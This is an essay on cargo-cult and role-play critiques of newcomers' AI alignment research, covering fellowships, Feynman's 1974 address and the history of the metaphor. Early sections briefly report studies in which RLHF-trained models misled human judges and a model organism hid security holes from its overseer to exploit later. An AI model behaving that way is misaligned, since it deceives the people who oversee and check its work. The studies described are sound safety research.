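# Cargo-cult and role-play critiques of early-career alignment research

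## Alignment research and how people enter it

Cargo-cult and role-play critiques of alignment research are complaints that many newcomers imitate the look of successful safety research without the reasoning that made it worth doing. They come mostly from people inside the field, in forum posts and comments. The cargo-cult label, the older of the two, goes back to a 1974 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman.

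Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their makers or users intend. It is the core of a slightly wider field, technical AI safety. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), defines this field as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Most training programmes and head-counts use the wider label.

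### Why success is hard to see

Engineers usually test a method by building something with it and using the result. Alignment researchers can't test their methods on the case that worries them most, an AI more capable than any that now exists. They work on present-day models and argue that the results will carry over. That argument can be wrong even when the results are right, since a method may work today only because people can still check a model's answers.

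*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong, Akbir Khan and colleagues, came out of the 2024 summer cohort of MATS, a research fellowship for people entering the field. The researchers tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. RLHF is a standard way of training a chatbot, in which people rate its answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, then compared the verdicts with an answer key. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing the judges. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on programming problems.

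The judges in the study by Wen and colleagues were in a hurry and might have caught more with extra time. But the researchers could spot the problem only because they had an answer key, and there is no answer key for work that no person can check.

A misaligned system might also have reasons to look well-behaved. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Lennart Finke, Hardik Bhatnagar, Euodia Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scans software for security holes and leaves some out of its report so that it can exploit them later. The report could look exactly like one from an honest model that found nothing. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see has been tampered with.

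An alignment project depends heavily on the argument that connects it to the future systems it is supposed to help with. A clean result on a current model doesn't supply that argument, and much of the criticism of newcomers is about projects that seem to lack one.

### The main kinds of work

The most abstract kind of alignment research is agent foundations, or the theory of agents. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study what it would mean for a system to have goals and beliefs, and when people would be justified in trusting it. One mentor in this area tells applicants on MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page that fit is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

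Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and colleagues used a second network to split a language model's activity into many components. Only a few of these were active at once, and they were easier to label than the neurons.

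Work on training methods tries to change what a model learns to do. The big companies put most of their people on this work. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind the usual approach, including that progress stays fairly smooth and that deceiving people at the first attempt would be hard for a model. Researchers also try to break these methods. In *"It's Just a Small Weapon"*, Mohammad Omar Khursheed, Thomas Morris and Fabien Roger (2026) taught a model to follow written principles and then rewarded it for breaking them. The model learned the bad behaviour easily, though it learned to answer harmful requests slightly more slowly than the original model did.

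Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. For *RE-Bench*, Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin, Joel Becker and colleagues built seven open-ended machine-learning tasks and had 61 human experts attempt them, to compare AI agents with people given the same amount of time.

Finally, researchers make some test models misaligned on purpose, so that they can try out methods for finding faults on a fault they already know about. These are called model organisms, after the flies and mice used in biology. Finke and colleagues trained theirs to withhold the security holes it found when it judged that its overseer didn't know about them, and to report honestly otherwise. They also had to make sure that the model could still find the holes after training, because otherwise its failure to report them would not be concealment.

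A common format in this work is the *toy model*, a small, simplified system built to study one feature of a larger one. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross trained tiny networks on a single piece of algebra. Their main case was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must name the one that results from doing both in turn. The task is small enough to try every input, which gave them a strict test of whether they understood the network. A good explanation should let them prove how accurate the network is with less computation than trying every input. The check based on their explanation ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This result doesn't establish whether the same method would work on a language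 model with billions of parameters.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Huy Nghiem, Maria Kostylew and Noam Kolt (2026) made one called *HireWatch*, which has 200 job-interview questions, some lawful under US employment law and some not. Models are scored on which questions they pick when acting as a hiring assistant. The 18 models tested mostly kept to the law until a manager's instruction or a company policy required them to break it.

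Every paper named so far has at least one MATS fellow as an author, so newcomers' work is not a separate, lesser category.

### How people get in

Alignment has no standard degree. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the routes into the field by how much preparation they require. Reading groups, weekend hackathons and writing in public require the least, and anyone can start them right away. Introductory courses come next, followed by programmes that offer a first project with a mentor, and then by competitive full-time fellowships. The post describes its placements as "somewhat vibes based", and a commenter objected to some of them, but the general order is not much disputed.

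BlueDot Impact runs the best-known courses, which its *About us* page traces to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. More than 10,000 people have now taken a BlueDot course, although that total includes courses in governance and biosecurity. The technical safety course lasts 30 hours, as does a project sprint in which participants make their own research contribution. Someone who takes both can therefore have a first piece of alignment research to show after about 60 hours.

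Funding is also available early. BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $20,000 for trying out an idea, and $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to move into the field.

MATS is the largest and best documented of the fellowships. Its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet with a mentor for at least an hour a week. They traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, provides housing and meals, and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing.

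Project ideas come from different sources in different streams. In the biggest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Fellows can also pitch their own. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows, while the agent-foundations mentor settles on a topic with each fellow by the second week. A fellow may therefore spend most of the programme on a project that someone else originally justified. Whether the fellow also comes to understand the justification depends on the mentor and on what happens in that weekly hour. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got one.

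Alignment research programmes are hard to get into. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Applicants could choose more than one track, and 1,683 chose empirical work while 687 chose theory. Applications had already grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's separation from academia. Rejection letters commonly include advice to publish work publicly, such as on GitHub or a forum. People therefore often finish one programme with a public paper or post and use it to get into the next.

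### How big the field is

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. Its author replied to a question in the comments that the estimates came from organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that the final number for each organisation was an intuitive guess.

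The technical figure is probably too low. The dataset lists 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought the safety team alone had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the numbers for earlier years, and suggested that the true figure was 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. Arb Research puts the company teams that adjust models after their initial training at more than 500 people "in some sense", and any total depends heavily on whether they count as safety researchers.

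By any of these counts, the field is small enough for one programme to shape it. By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. If newcomers do pick up bad research habits, those habits will soon spread through the field.

### Why the argument happens on forums

Much of the field's discussion takes place on two connected websites. LessWrong is a public forum about rationality, philosophy, AI and many other subjects. In 2018, its team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that uses the same database. The Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its guide, which includes the section *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post there without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. Working on alignment professionally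 is not enough to qualify for membership. The guide recommends that newcomers write up their thoughts on LessWrong and get comments there from the people they hope to join.

The founders chose a forum over a journal because posts appear immediately and readers can rate and link to them. They also thought a forum suited a field that had not yet agreed on its basic problems and methods. Speed has become more important since. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues, their reasons included not knowing how to write a machine-learning paper and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

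The founders of a new Alignment Journal say that feedback on forums is uneven, with a few popular posts getting close scrutiny while most others never get a deep reading from an expert. They also say that traditional journals are slow and often lack familiarity with the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over understanding. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open to all authors in October. Its founders plan to reject benchmark papers without review, along with interpretability results that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

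The critiques of newcomers appeared in the same places, so most are also posts and comments, written quickly and often from personal experience. Critics make three accusations. The copying charge is that a project reproduces the outward features of good research without the reasoning that justified them. The role-play charge is that a person is acting as a researcher would instead of trying to solve the problem, usually without noticing. The third charge is that the work, however competent, misses the hard parts, meaning the difficulties the critic thinks any solution for superhuman AI must overcome.

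## What Feynman meant by cargo-cult science, and whether the comparison is fair

The copying charge gets its best-known name from *Cargo Cult Science*, Richard Feynman's 1974 commencement address at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Its central image, an airstrip where no planes land, is easy to remember and to separate from his argument.

Feynman started from an old rule for judging ideas: try one, and drop it if it doesn't work. He then looked for respectable modern practices to which people hadn't applied it. He said that experts kept improving the methods for teaching children to read, yet reading scores kept falling or barely rose. He also said that there was plenty of theory about how to treat criminals but no progress in reducing crime. Because people called both subjects scientific, a teacher with a good idea of her own might defer to the experts.

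Feynman described this kind of work with a story about islanders in the South Seas. During the war they had seen planes land with useful goods, and they wanted it to happen again. So they made runways with fires along the sides and a hut for a controller, who sat inside wearing wooden headphones with bars of bamboo sticking out as antennas. Feynman said the form was perfect, but no planes came.

Feynman thought it would be hard to explain to the islanders what they lacked, and that better headphones wouldn't help. But he could name one thing generally missing among the researchers he criticized, which was scientific integrity, "a kind of leaning over backwards" to show how you might be wrong. A field can have laboratories, statistics and journals and still lack it. He also attributed much of the failure to subjects that are hard and don't suit the scientific method.

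Feynman worried more about self-deception than fraud. He warned the graduates that "you are the easiest person to fool", and thought that once researchers had avoided fooling themselves, ordinary honesty would be enough to keep them from fooling other scientists.

### What he asked of researchers

Most of the address is about what this integrity requires in practice. Researchers should report anything that might make their result invalid, including other possible explanations and how they ruled them out. Feynman contrasted this with an advertisement that said Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true but misleading, because no oil soaks through food at a certain temperature, and all oils, including Wesson, do at another.

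Someone who proposes a theory has to list the facts that disagree with it as well as those that agree. The theory should also get something right beyond the facts that suggested it. A theory built to fit ten observations will fit those ten whether or not it is true, so only further observations can count in its favour.

Feynman also said researchers should decide to publish before they know how the result will come out. If they publish only the results that suit them, they can make almost any argument look good. He applied this to scientists who advise governments. Suppose a senator asks whether to drill a hole in his state, and the adviser thinks another state would be better. If the advice is published only when politicians like it, Feynman said, they are using the adviser.

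Feynman's last requirement was to repeat the original experiment before changing it. A psychology student at Cornell told him that others had found that rats did something, A, under conditions X, and she wanted to see whether they would still do A under conditions Y. Feynman told her to run X in her own laboratory first. Otherwise, if the rats behaved differently, she couldn't tell whether the new conditions or something else about her laboratory had caused it. She liked the idea, but her professor refused to let her do it because someone had already done that experiment and repeating it would waste time.

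Feynman found physicists doing the same thing. A researcher at the National Accelerator Laboratory had to compare his heavy hydrogen results with light hydrogen data from someone else's experiment on different apparatus, because the laboratory wouldn't give him machine time for a measurement that would produce nothing new. In this case the researcher knew what a proper comparison needed, and Feynman blamed the managers, who wanted new results to keep funding coming in.

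Feynman also thought scientists had a duty to be honest with the public, though he considered this less essential to the science. A friend who worked on cosmology was going on the radio and wondered how to explain the applications of his work. Feynman told him there weren't any. The friend objected that saying so would end support for the work, but Feynman thought any other answer would be dishonest.

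### The rats that listened to the floor

The experiment Feynman described in most detail in the address was from 1937, and he credited it to "a man named Young." Young had a long corridor with doors on one side where the rats came in and doors on the other side with the food behind them. He wanted to train the rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. Instead they went to the door where the food had been the time before. The corridor looked the same all the way along, so they had to be recognising that door by something Young hadn't noticed.

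He tried the possibilities one at a time. He painted the doors so that their textures matched exactly, but the rats could still tell. He used chemicals to change the smell after each run, then covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't steer by the lights and layout of the laboratory, but they could still tell. Finally he found that they were going by the sound of the floor under them. When he put the corridor in sand, the rats lost this last clue and had to learn the third-door rule. If he relaxed any of his precautions, they could tell again.

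Young learned little about rats, but his work mattered to everyone who ran them through mazes. Without his precautions, a rat that seemed to have learned a rule might only be responding to the sound of the floor. Feynman said he looked up later experiments and found that the researchers never mentioned Young or used sand to keep the floor from giving the rats cues. He called that kind of neglect characteristic of cargo-cult science.

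Feynman gave no reference for the maze experiment, and for a long time nobody could find it. According to Gwern Branwen's *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, the obvious candidate was Paul Thomas Young, an animal psychologist with a Cornell doctorate, but nothing in his publications matched. In April 2023 a reader named Frederic Bush used a simple search to find two books that had become searchable only in 2019. One, a 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla, describes a 1931 master's thesis by Quin Curtis, who covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand and found that his rats did much worse in the maze. The thesis was part of a long programme on "floor cues" under John Shepard at the University of Michigan. Branwen concludes that Mr Young was probably Curtis and that Feynman misremembered the name.

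So the experiment, or something very close to it, did take place. Feynman was also right that hardly anyone cited it. Branwen found one citation of the thesis, from 1948, by an author who had read about it only in the textbook. But most psychologists had little chance to read the work, so the lack of citations doesn't have to mean that they didn't care. Shepard was a perfectionist who published about a page on floor cues in 1929 and almost nothing more for thirty years. When he tried to publish a full account around 1959, the journal's editor rejected it, believing that psychologists had long known about floor cues.

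Psychologists had also worried about hidden clues for decades. Branwen traces the argument over which senses rats use in mazes to 1908, and describes one researcher who washed his maze every day to remove smells. He also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who helped out in B. F. Skinner's Harvard laboratory in the late 1940s. Skinner had moved his animals into sealed boxes that shut out light and sound. Minsky recalled that, according to laboratory folklore, Skinner did this because someone had found that rats could steer by distant things such as the look of the ceiling.

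Branwen's answer to whether the rat story shows cargo-cult science is "Maybe". The discovery was important and researchers ignored it, but he doubts that heeding it would have changed much of the later maze research. The story is still an excellent lesson in how to control an experiment, but it is much weaker as evidence that researchers across a whole field refused to look at their own errors.

### The electron's charge after Millikan

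Feynman took another example from physics, his own subject. Early in the twentieth century, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil. According to the American Physical Society, the drops fell through a pinhole into a space between two metal plates 16 millimetres apart, where X-rays had ionised the air so that the drops could pick up a charge. Millikan measured by eye how fast a drop fell, which gave its size and mass. He then put a high voltage across the plates and measured how fast the drop rose, which gave the electric force on it and so its charge.

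Both speeds depend on air resistance, so the calculation needs the viscosity of air, which measures how strongly air resists motion through it. The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity to the power of 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low gives a charge about 0.6% too low, roughly the size of Millikan's error.

Feynman was interested in the later measurements, which he said each came out a little higher than the last until they settled at the right number. Physicists who got a value well above Millikan's assumed something had gone wrong and looked until they found a reason to discard it, but they didn't look so hard when a value was close to his.

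The published values don't show a slow climb. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects figures from 1913 to 1951, and some of them appear below in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Researchers | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
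| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Combined data | 1.60185 ± 0.00002 |

Measured values of the electron's charge stay near Millikan's until the late 1920s, then jump as physicists develop the X-ray method. By 1931, one measurement had overshot the modern value. The 1936 oil-drop result was lower than Millikan's. Wadlund's 1928 figure fits Feynman's account best, because it came from a different method but almost exactly matched Millikan's wrong value. It differed from the correct value by more than four times its stated uncertainty.

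Physicists also discussed the conflict openly. DavePhD's answer on the website Skeptics Stack Exchange quotes a 1935 review that reported two rival values differing by more than 7 parts in 1,000. NIST, the US standards agency, says that in the later 1930s physicists traced the main cause of the discrepancy to Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air, which rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students.

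Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* gives a better example of the habit Feynman had in mind. It describes measurements of the g-factor, a number that relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. The correct value is about 2. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected 1 and reported 1.02. Around the same time, the American physicist Barnett did two sets of experiments and got 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

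Feynman told the graduates that physicists had learned these tricks and no longer had "that kind of a disease". Jeng gives reason to doubt this, reporting that measurements of one quantity in particle physics made before 1973, the year before the address, differ systematically from later ones.

Jeng also describes a remedy. A group led by the physicist Fairbank was looking for free quarks, which should have a charge of one third or two thirds of an electron's. The group's measurements were very close to plus and minus one third, but the calculations were complicated and other physicists suspected wishful thinking. So the group added a random number to the data, did all the calculations without knowing the number, and subtracted it at the end. This time the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which didn't fit the quark theory or any other major theory. Nobody had accused the group of lying, but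 they needed a procedure that kept them from seeing which answer they were heading for, because intending to be honest would not have been enough.

### Training only the students who get results

The example most relevant to newcomers comes near the end of the address. Feynman described experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP) by J. B. Rhine and others, in which the effects shrank and gradually disappeared as the experimenters improved their methods. He then described a talk by the outgoing director of the Institute of Parapsychology, whom he didn't name. The director advised his successors to train only students who had already shown they could get ESP results, and not to waste time on keen students who got only chance results.

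Suppose the director applied such a rule to 100 students with no special powers, keeping only those whose scores would come up by luck one time in twenty. About five would pass. Any students who carelessly let subjects see the cards would pass more often than the careful ones. The institute would then have a staff selected for luck and bad technique, all of whom could sincerely report a success.

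Feynman thought it very dangerous to teach students how to get certain results instead of how to do an honest experiment. No course he knew of specifically taught students how to avoid fooling themselves, and he said teachers just hoped they would pick it up "by osmosis". A training programme that chooses people by their finished papers runs some of the same risk, although readers can at least check a paper, unlike an ESP score.

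### Where the phrase came from

The comparison between science and cargo cults predates Feynman. Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, found it in a 1961 article by the historian Hunter Dupree, who complained that people who knew science only through its products were "held in thrall". Derek de Solla Price used the phrase in 1963 to explain why scientists' salaries and research funds were rising. Both were writing about how society regarded science, whereas Feynman used the phrase to accuse researchers of doing science badly.

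The term "cargo cult" began as an insult. Lindstrom (2018), in *Cargo cults*, traces it to a November 1945 issue of *Pacific Islands Monthly*, a colonial news magazine. A resident named Norris Mervyn Bird was worried about unrest among the people of New Guinea and blamed it partly on missionaries who had taught them that all people are equal. Within a few years, anthropologists took up the term and also applied it to earlier movements, including one around 1920 that officials had called the "Vailala Madness".

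Cargo cults were religious and political movements in Melanesia, which includes New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Typically a prophet relayed a message from ancestral spirits that goods would arrive if people lived in harmony and took up certain rituals, such as marching, dancing and raising flags. One survey counted 185 such movements. Some followers wanted tinned food, tools and money, but Lindstrom says that "cargo" could also mean salvation, respect or freedom from colonial rule, and that anthropologists have argued for decades about which of these mattered most.

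In the late 1930s, people on the island of Tanna began to speak of a figure called John Frum, who told them to return to their old lands and to the dancing and kava drinking that missionaries had tried to stop. He also predicted material help from America, and in 1942 American forces landed in the islands and built bases. In what is now Papua New Guinea, another leader, Paliau Maloat, came home after the Japanese had conscripted him and urged villages to share their gardens and fishing grounds. Voters elected him to the country's parliament in 1968. Few new movements of this kind appeared after most of the colonies became independent in the 1970s, but some of the old ones survive as churches or political organisations. Lindstrom reports that most anthropologists have given up the label "cargo cult" as misleading and even embarrassing, though a few still defend it as useful for comparing movements.

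### The objections to the metaphor

The programmer Ken Shirriff makes the fullest case against the phrase in a blog post, *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025), which argues that the popular story is mostly fiction. The movements began well before the Second World War, and their followers expected ships much more often than planes. Shirriff found only a few wooden aircraft in reliable sources. He suspects that the familiar scene comes from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational Italian film of 1962 that ends with islanders waiting beside a bamboo plane on a mountaintop runway. A cinema 11 miles from Caltech showed the film two months before Feynman's address, but Shirriff can't prove that Feynman saw it there. Aubin suggests a less sensational source, a 1959 *Scientific American* article by the anthropologist Peter Worsley, which describes islanders preparing airfields, roads and docks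 for magic ships and planes.

Shirriff's own notes show that the airstrip story has some basis in fact. A 1943 patrol found a bamboo "wireless house" with a rope for an aerial, and *Time* reported in 1971 that villagers had cut airstrips in the forest for planes that never came. Planes did come to an airstrip that the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cleared with hand tools in 1966. A patrol found it usable, and Baptist missionaries began landing every month with medicine and goods for a store. Feynman presented some unusual details as the whole of a cargo cult and left out the prophets, the ancestors and the colonial government.

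Shirriff objects morally to these omissions because they leave a funny story about natives who misunderstood aeroplanes. Colonists had taken people's land, forced them to work and flogged them, and more than 15,000 civilians died in Papua and New Guinea during the war. Some of the movements also did great harm, as villagers expecting cargo killed their pigs and stopped tending their crops. Shirriff adds that he isn't criticising Feynman, and that using the phrase doesn't make someone a bad person.

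His remaining objection is that people use the phrase in contradictory ways. This is the most relevant objection for a technical field, because it would hold even if the history were perfect. The *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defined cargo-cult programming in 1991 as adding code that serves no real purpose. As Shirriff points out, such a program usually works, though its author doesn't understand why. Feynman's cargo-cult science, by contrast, has no chance of working. Outside science and programming, the phrase often just means wanting something for nothing. Lindstrom's *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013) found it applied to American presidential candidates and to the belief that baseball pitchers should finish the games they start, and concluded that it can now mean almost anything a critic dislikes.

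The cargo-cult criticism of alignment research is ambiguous in the same way. A critic who calls a newcomer's interpretability paper cargo-culted might mean that the result is false, that it is true but the newcomer can't explain why the method works, or that nobody needed the result. These complaints require different evidence, and a researcher who wants to answer has to guess which one the critic is making.

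In *Interrogating the "cargo cult science" metaphor* (2025), the statisticians Megan Higgs and Andrew Gelman argue that the phrase encourages critics to move from criticising a discipline's methods to criticising the individuals who use them. Researchers mostly learn their methods from teachers and journals, and have complicated reasons for following them. The metaphor also seems to imply that the islanders failed because they lacked honesty, but honesty could not have given them an aircraft industry.

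This is a slightly unfair reading of the 1974 text. Feynman said that the researchers lacked integrity, but never said so of the islanders. He also blamed institutions. He criticized the accelerator's managers, and ended by wishing the graduates a place to work where they wouldn't have to give up their integrity to keep their jobs or funding. Gelman has accepted that Feynman may not have meant the comparison that way, and says that he and Higgs were concerned mainly with how people use the term now.

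They have a strong point about present-day use, especially when it comes to newcomers. Someone on a short fellowship, working on a mentor's idea, didn't design those conditions. If the work is hurried and imitative, the schedule may explain it better than the fellow's character. Gelman also points out in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc.* that the islanders were far removed from Western society, while many producers of junk science are well connected in universities and the media. People entering alignment are somewhere in between, because they can read the published papers but often haven't heard the conversations in which someone decided a paper was worth writing.

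In Aubin's kinder account of imitation, small research groups copy the grant-writing style, team-building and buzzwords of big science because funding and recognition depend on them. The groups may understand well what they are doing. A critic can therefore learn very little from a paper's form about what its author understands.

### What is left without the phrase

Little of Feynman's argument depends on the islanders. He asks whether a researcher reported what might be wrong with the work, tested the theory on something new, reran the original experiment before changing it, and would have published a disappointing result. Anyone with the paper and the data can start to answer these questions, for an alignment project as well as for a rat-maze experiment.

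The comparison fits alignment badly in one respect. In the story everyone can see that no planes have landed, and Feynman begins from failures he thinks are just as visible, such as reading scores that don't rise. The systems that most worry alignment researchers don't exist yet, so a critic can't point to a comparable failure. A critic who says the work will fail is making a prediction about those systems, and may also be wrong. This makes Feynman's requirements more important, because mistakes will take longer to correct. It also makes a bare accusation of cargo-culting harder to support.

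Feynman's standard also leaves out half of the copying charge. His questions help to establish whether a result is true, but are much less help in judging whether it was worth finding out. A newcomer could repeat the original experiment, list every weakness and publish a negative result in full, and still be unable to say what the work has to do with making future AI systems safe.

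## Copying the form of an alignment paper

A critic who accuses an author of copying should be able to point to the copied part of the project. A feature is copied in this sense if the author can't explain its purpose in the original paper, or if it no longer serves that purpose in the new project.

Finke and colleagues trained a model organism to leave security holes out of its reports. They checked that the model could still find the holes, because a model that has lost the ability isn't concealing anything. If a newcomer builds a similar model and runs a similar check only because the earlier paper had one, and can't say what would go wrong without it, the check is a copy. It is also a copy if the newcomer fully understands the check but tests the model on easier holes than the ones it leaves out, because the model could pass and still be unable to find the harder ones.

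A reader can tell from the paper that a check is too easy. Finding out whether the author understands it usually means asking.

Sometimes nobody knows what a feature of the original paper did, so beginners aren't the only ones who can't explain a step. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of the breakthrough 2012 paper on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That paper introduced several techniques at once without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt think waiting for those tests may not have been worth it, since the experiments were so expensive. But anyone who followed the whole method copied some useless parts, and the researchers who devised it couldn't have told them which.

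### Paper structure

A paper reporting experiments usually opens with a reason for doing them. It then compares the new method with simpler ones and ends with a list of limitations. Many papers also include ablations, experiments in which the researchers remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. If a team makes five changes and reports one improvement, a single change may have produced all of it. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who re-examined improvements that researchers had credited to new network designs. They found that better tuning of the settings explained the improvements, and that a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best when tuned as carefully as the others.

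A paper can have all of these parts without helping the reader check anything. An author might remove only the components nobody thought were important, or admit to using a small model but omit the one possibility that would overturn the conclusion. The opening argument is especially easy to copy in alignment because so many papers begin with the same worry about powerful future systems. If that argument would fit just as well in a paper about a different method, it gives no particular reason for running the experiment the paper reports.

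Authors copy the structure partly because reviewers reward it. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that overworked reviewers fall back on a checklist and favour formulaic papers over more ambitious ones that don't fit the template. The structure has also become easy to produce. Raffel (2026) says in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that a coding agent given a few papers and a generic outline can write a plausible submission in a few hours.

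### Toy models and benchmarks

A researcher who builds a toy model gives up realism and should gain something that a full-sized system can't offer. Wu and colleagues used tiny algebra networks, which let them test their explanation with a proof of accuracy. A newcomer might train a network on another small piece of algebra, find tidy patterns inside it and base an explanation on how they look. That work would give up just as much realism without producing a proof.

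A toy model also has to share the feature being studied with the larger system. Researchers can easily lose this connection when they build one toy model on another and choose a task because there is an earlier paper to compare with. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler made a similar complaint about larger models, writing that a "concerning amount" of alignment research fixes faults in present-day models with little reason to expect the fixes to work on more powerful ones. He gave no count, so this is his impression, but a network that only does algebra is much further from those more powerful models than a chatbot is.

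A toy model's weak resemblance to the system it stands for matters less if the researcher is using it to test a method. A method for explaining networks that fails on a tiny one probably won't work on a large one, so a failure is much more informative than a success. A toy model that someone built for good reasons can still mislead, but that is a different fault from copying.

A benchmark has to measure what it is named after, a property called *construct validity*. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2016 study in which Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a reading comprehension test based on news articles. They found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence and that only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simple models also did better on the test than the complicated ones researchers had tried before.

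*HireWatch*, the benchmark of job-interview questions, uses US employment law to determine which questions a hiring assistant shouldn't pick. Suppose a newcomer keeps the format of questions and scores, but changes the subject to manipulation and decides alone, in an afternoon, which answers count as manipulative. The new benchmark will still rank models, but by how far they agree with one person's quick judgement, which readers can't check against an outside standard.

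### Mathematics as decoration

Theorists can also copy form. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying the claim. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not endorsing it. Steinhardt cites his own discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the algorithm he was proposing but might have made the paper look deep.

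Their best example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about how Adam behaves on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. But the paper was mostly about training neural networks, where the problems don't have this shape, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam had performed well in experiments all along, so the theorem can't have been what made it worth using.

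In September 2022, David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, his post on why he chose academia over industry. He argued that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lacked machine learning's standards of rigour, so trends and personalities had too much influence on which work people admired. A commenter added that this gave authors an incentive to use mathematics that impresses but is "too low-level to yield a useful claim", and to rely on complicated philosophy without doing any experiments. The commenter cited Lipton and Steinhardt and predicted that the forums would soon reproduce many of the failures the pair describe.

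The commenter named no alignment paper that had done this. They suggested it might be less common in alignment than in other fields because people who think alignment is the most important research question may not want to draw attention away from better work just to advance their careers.

Another participant gave a rule of thumb for when formal work is useful. Someone introducing a very new idea can be informal, because the aim is to find out whether it is promising and where it confuses people. Once there is a large literature and everyone seems to be talking past each other, further progress probably needs precise definitions. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation themselves to make a prediction or get a system to work. A theorem the author would never use this way was probably included for the reviewers.

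### Reading groups and the mainstream

The best-known post to use the cargo-cult label in alignment is about reading papers, which newcomers usually do before they write any. In *Paper reading as a Cargo Cult* (2022), the LessWrong user jam-mosig criticises groups that meet regularly to study alignment posts and papers, and admits to having belonged to one. The typical group follows a four-step pattern:

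1. Members list papers and vote on which to read next.
2. Everyone reads the winner.
3. Anyone who doesn't understand something asks about it, and the group discusses it until everyone claims to understand or they agree that the paper is unclear or wrong.
4. They repeat the process.

In jam-mosig's view, only the discussion in step 3 has some merit, and the rest imitates research. Researchers read a paper closely because they have a question and think the paper might help answer it. The group reads closely without a question, so its reading is a copy in the sense defined above.

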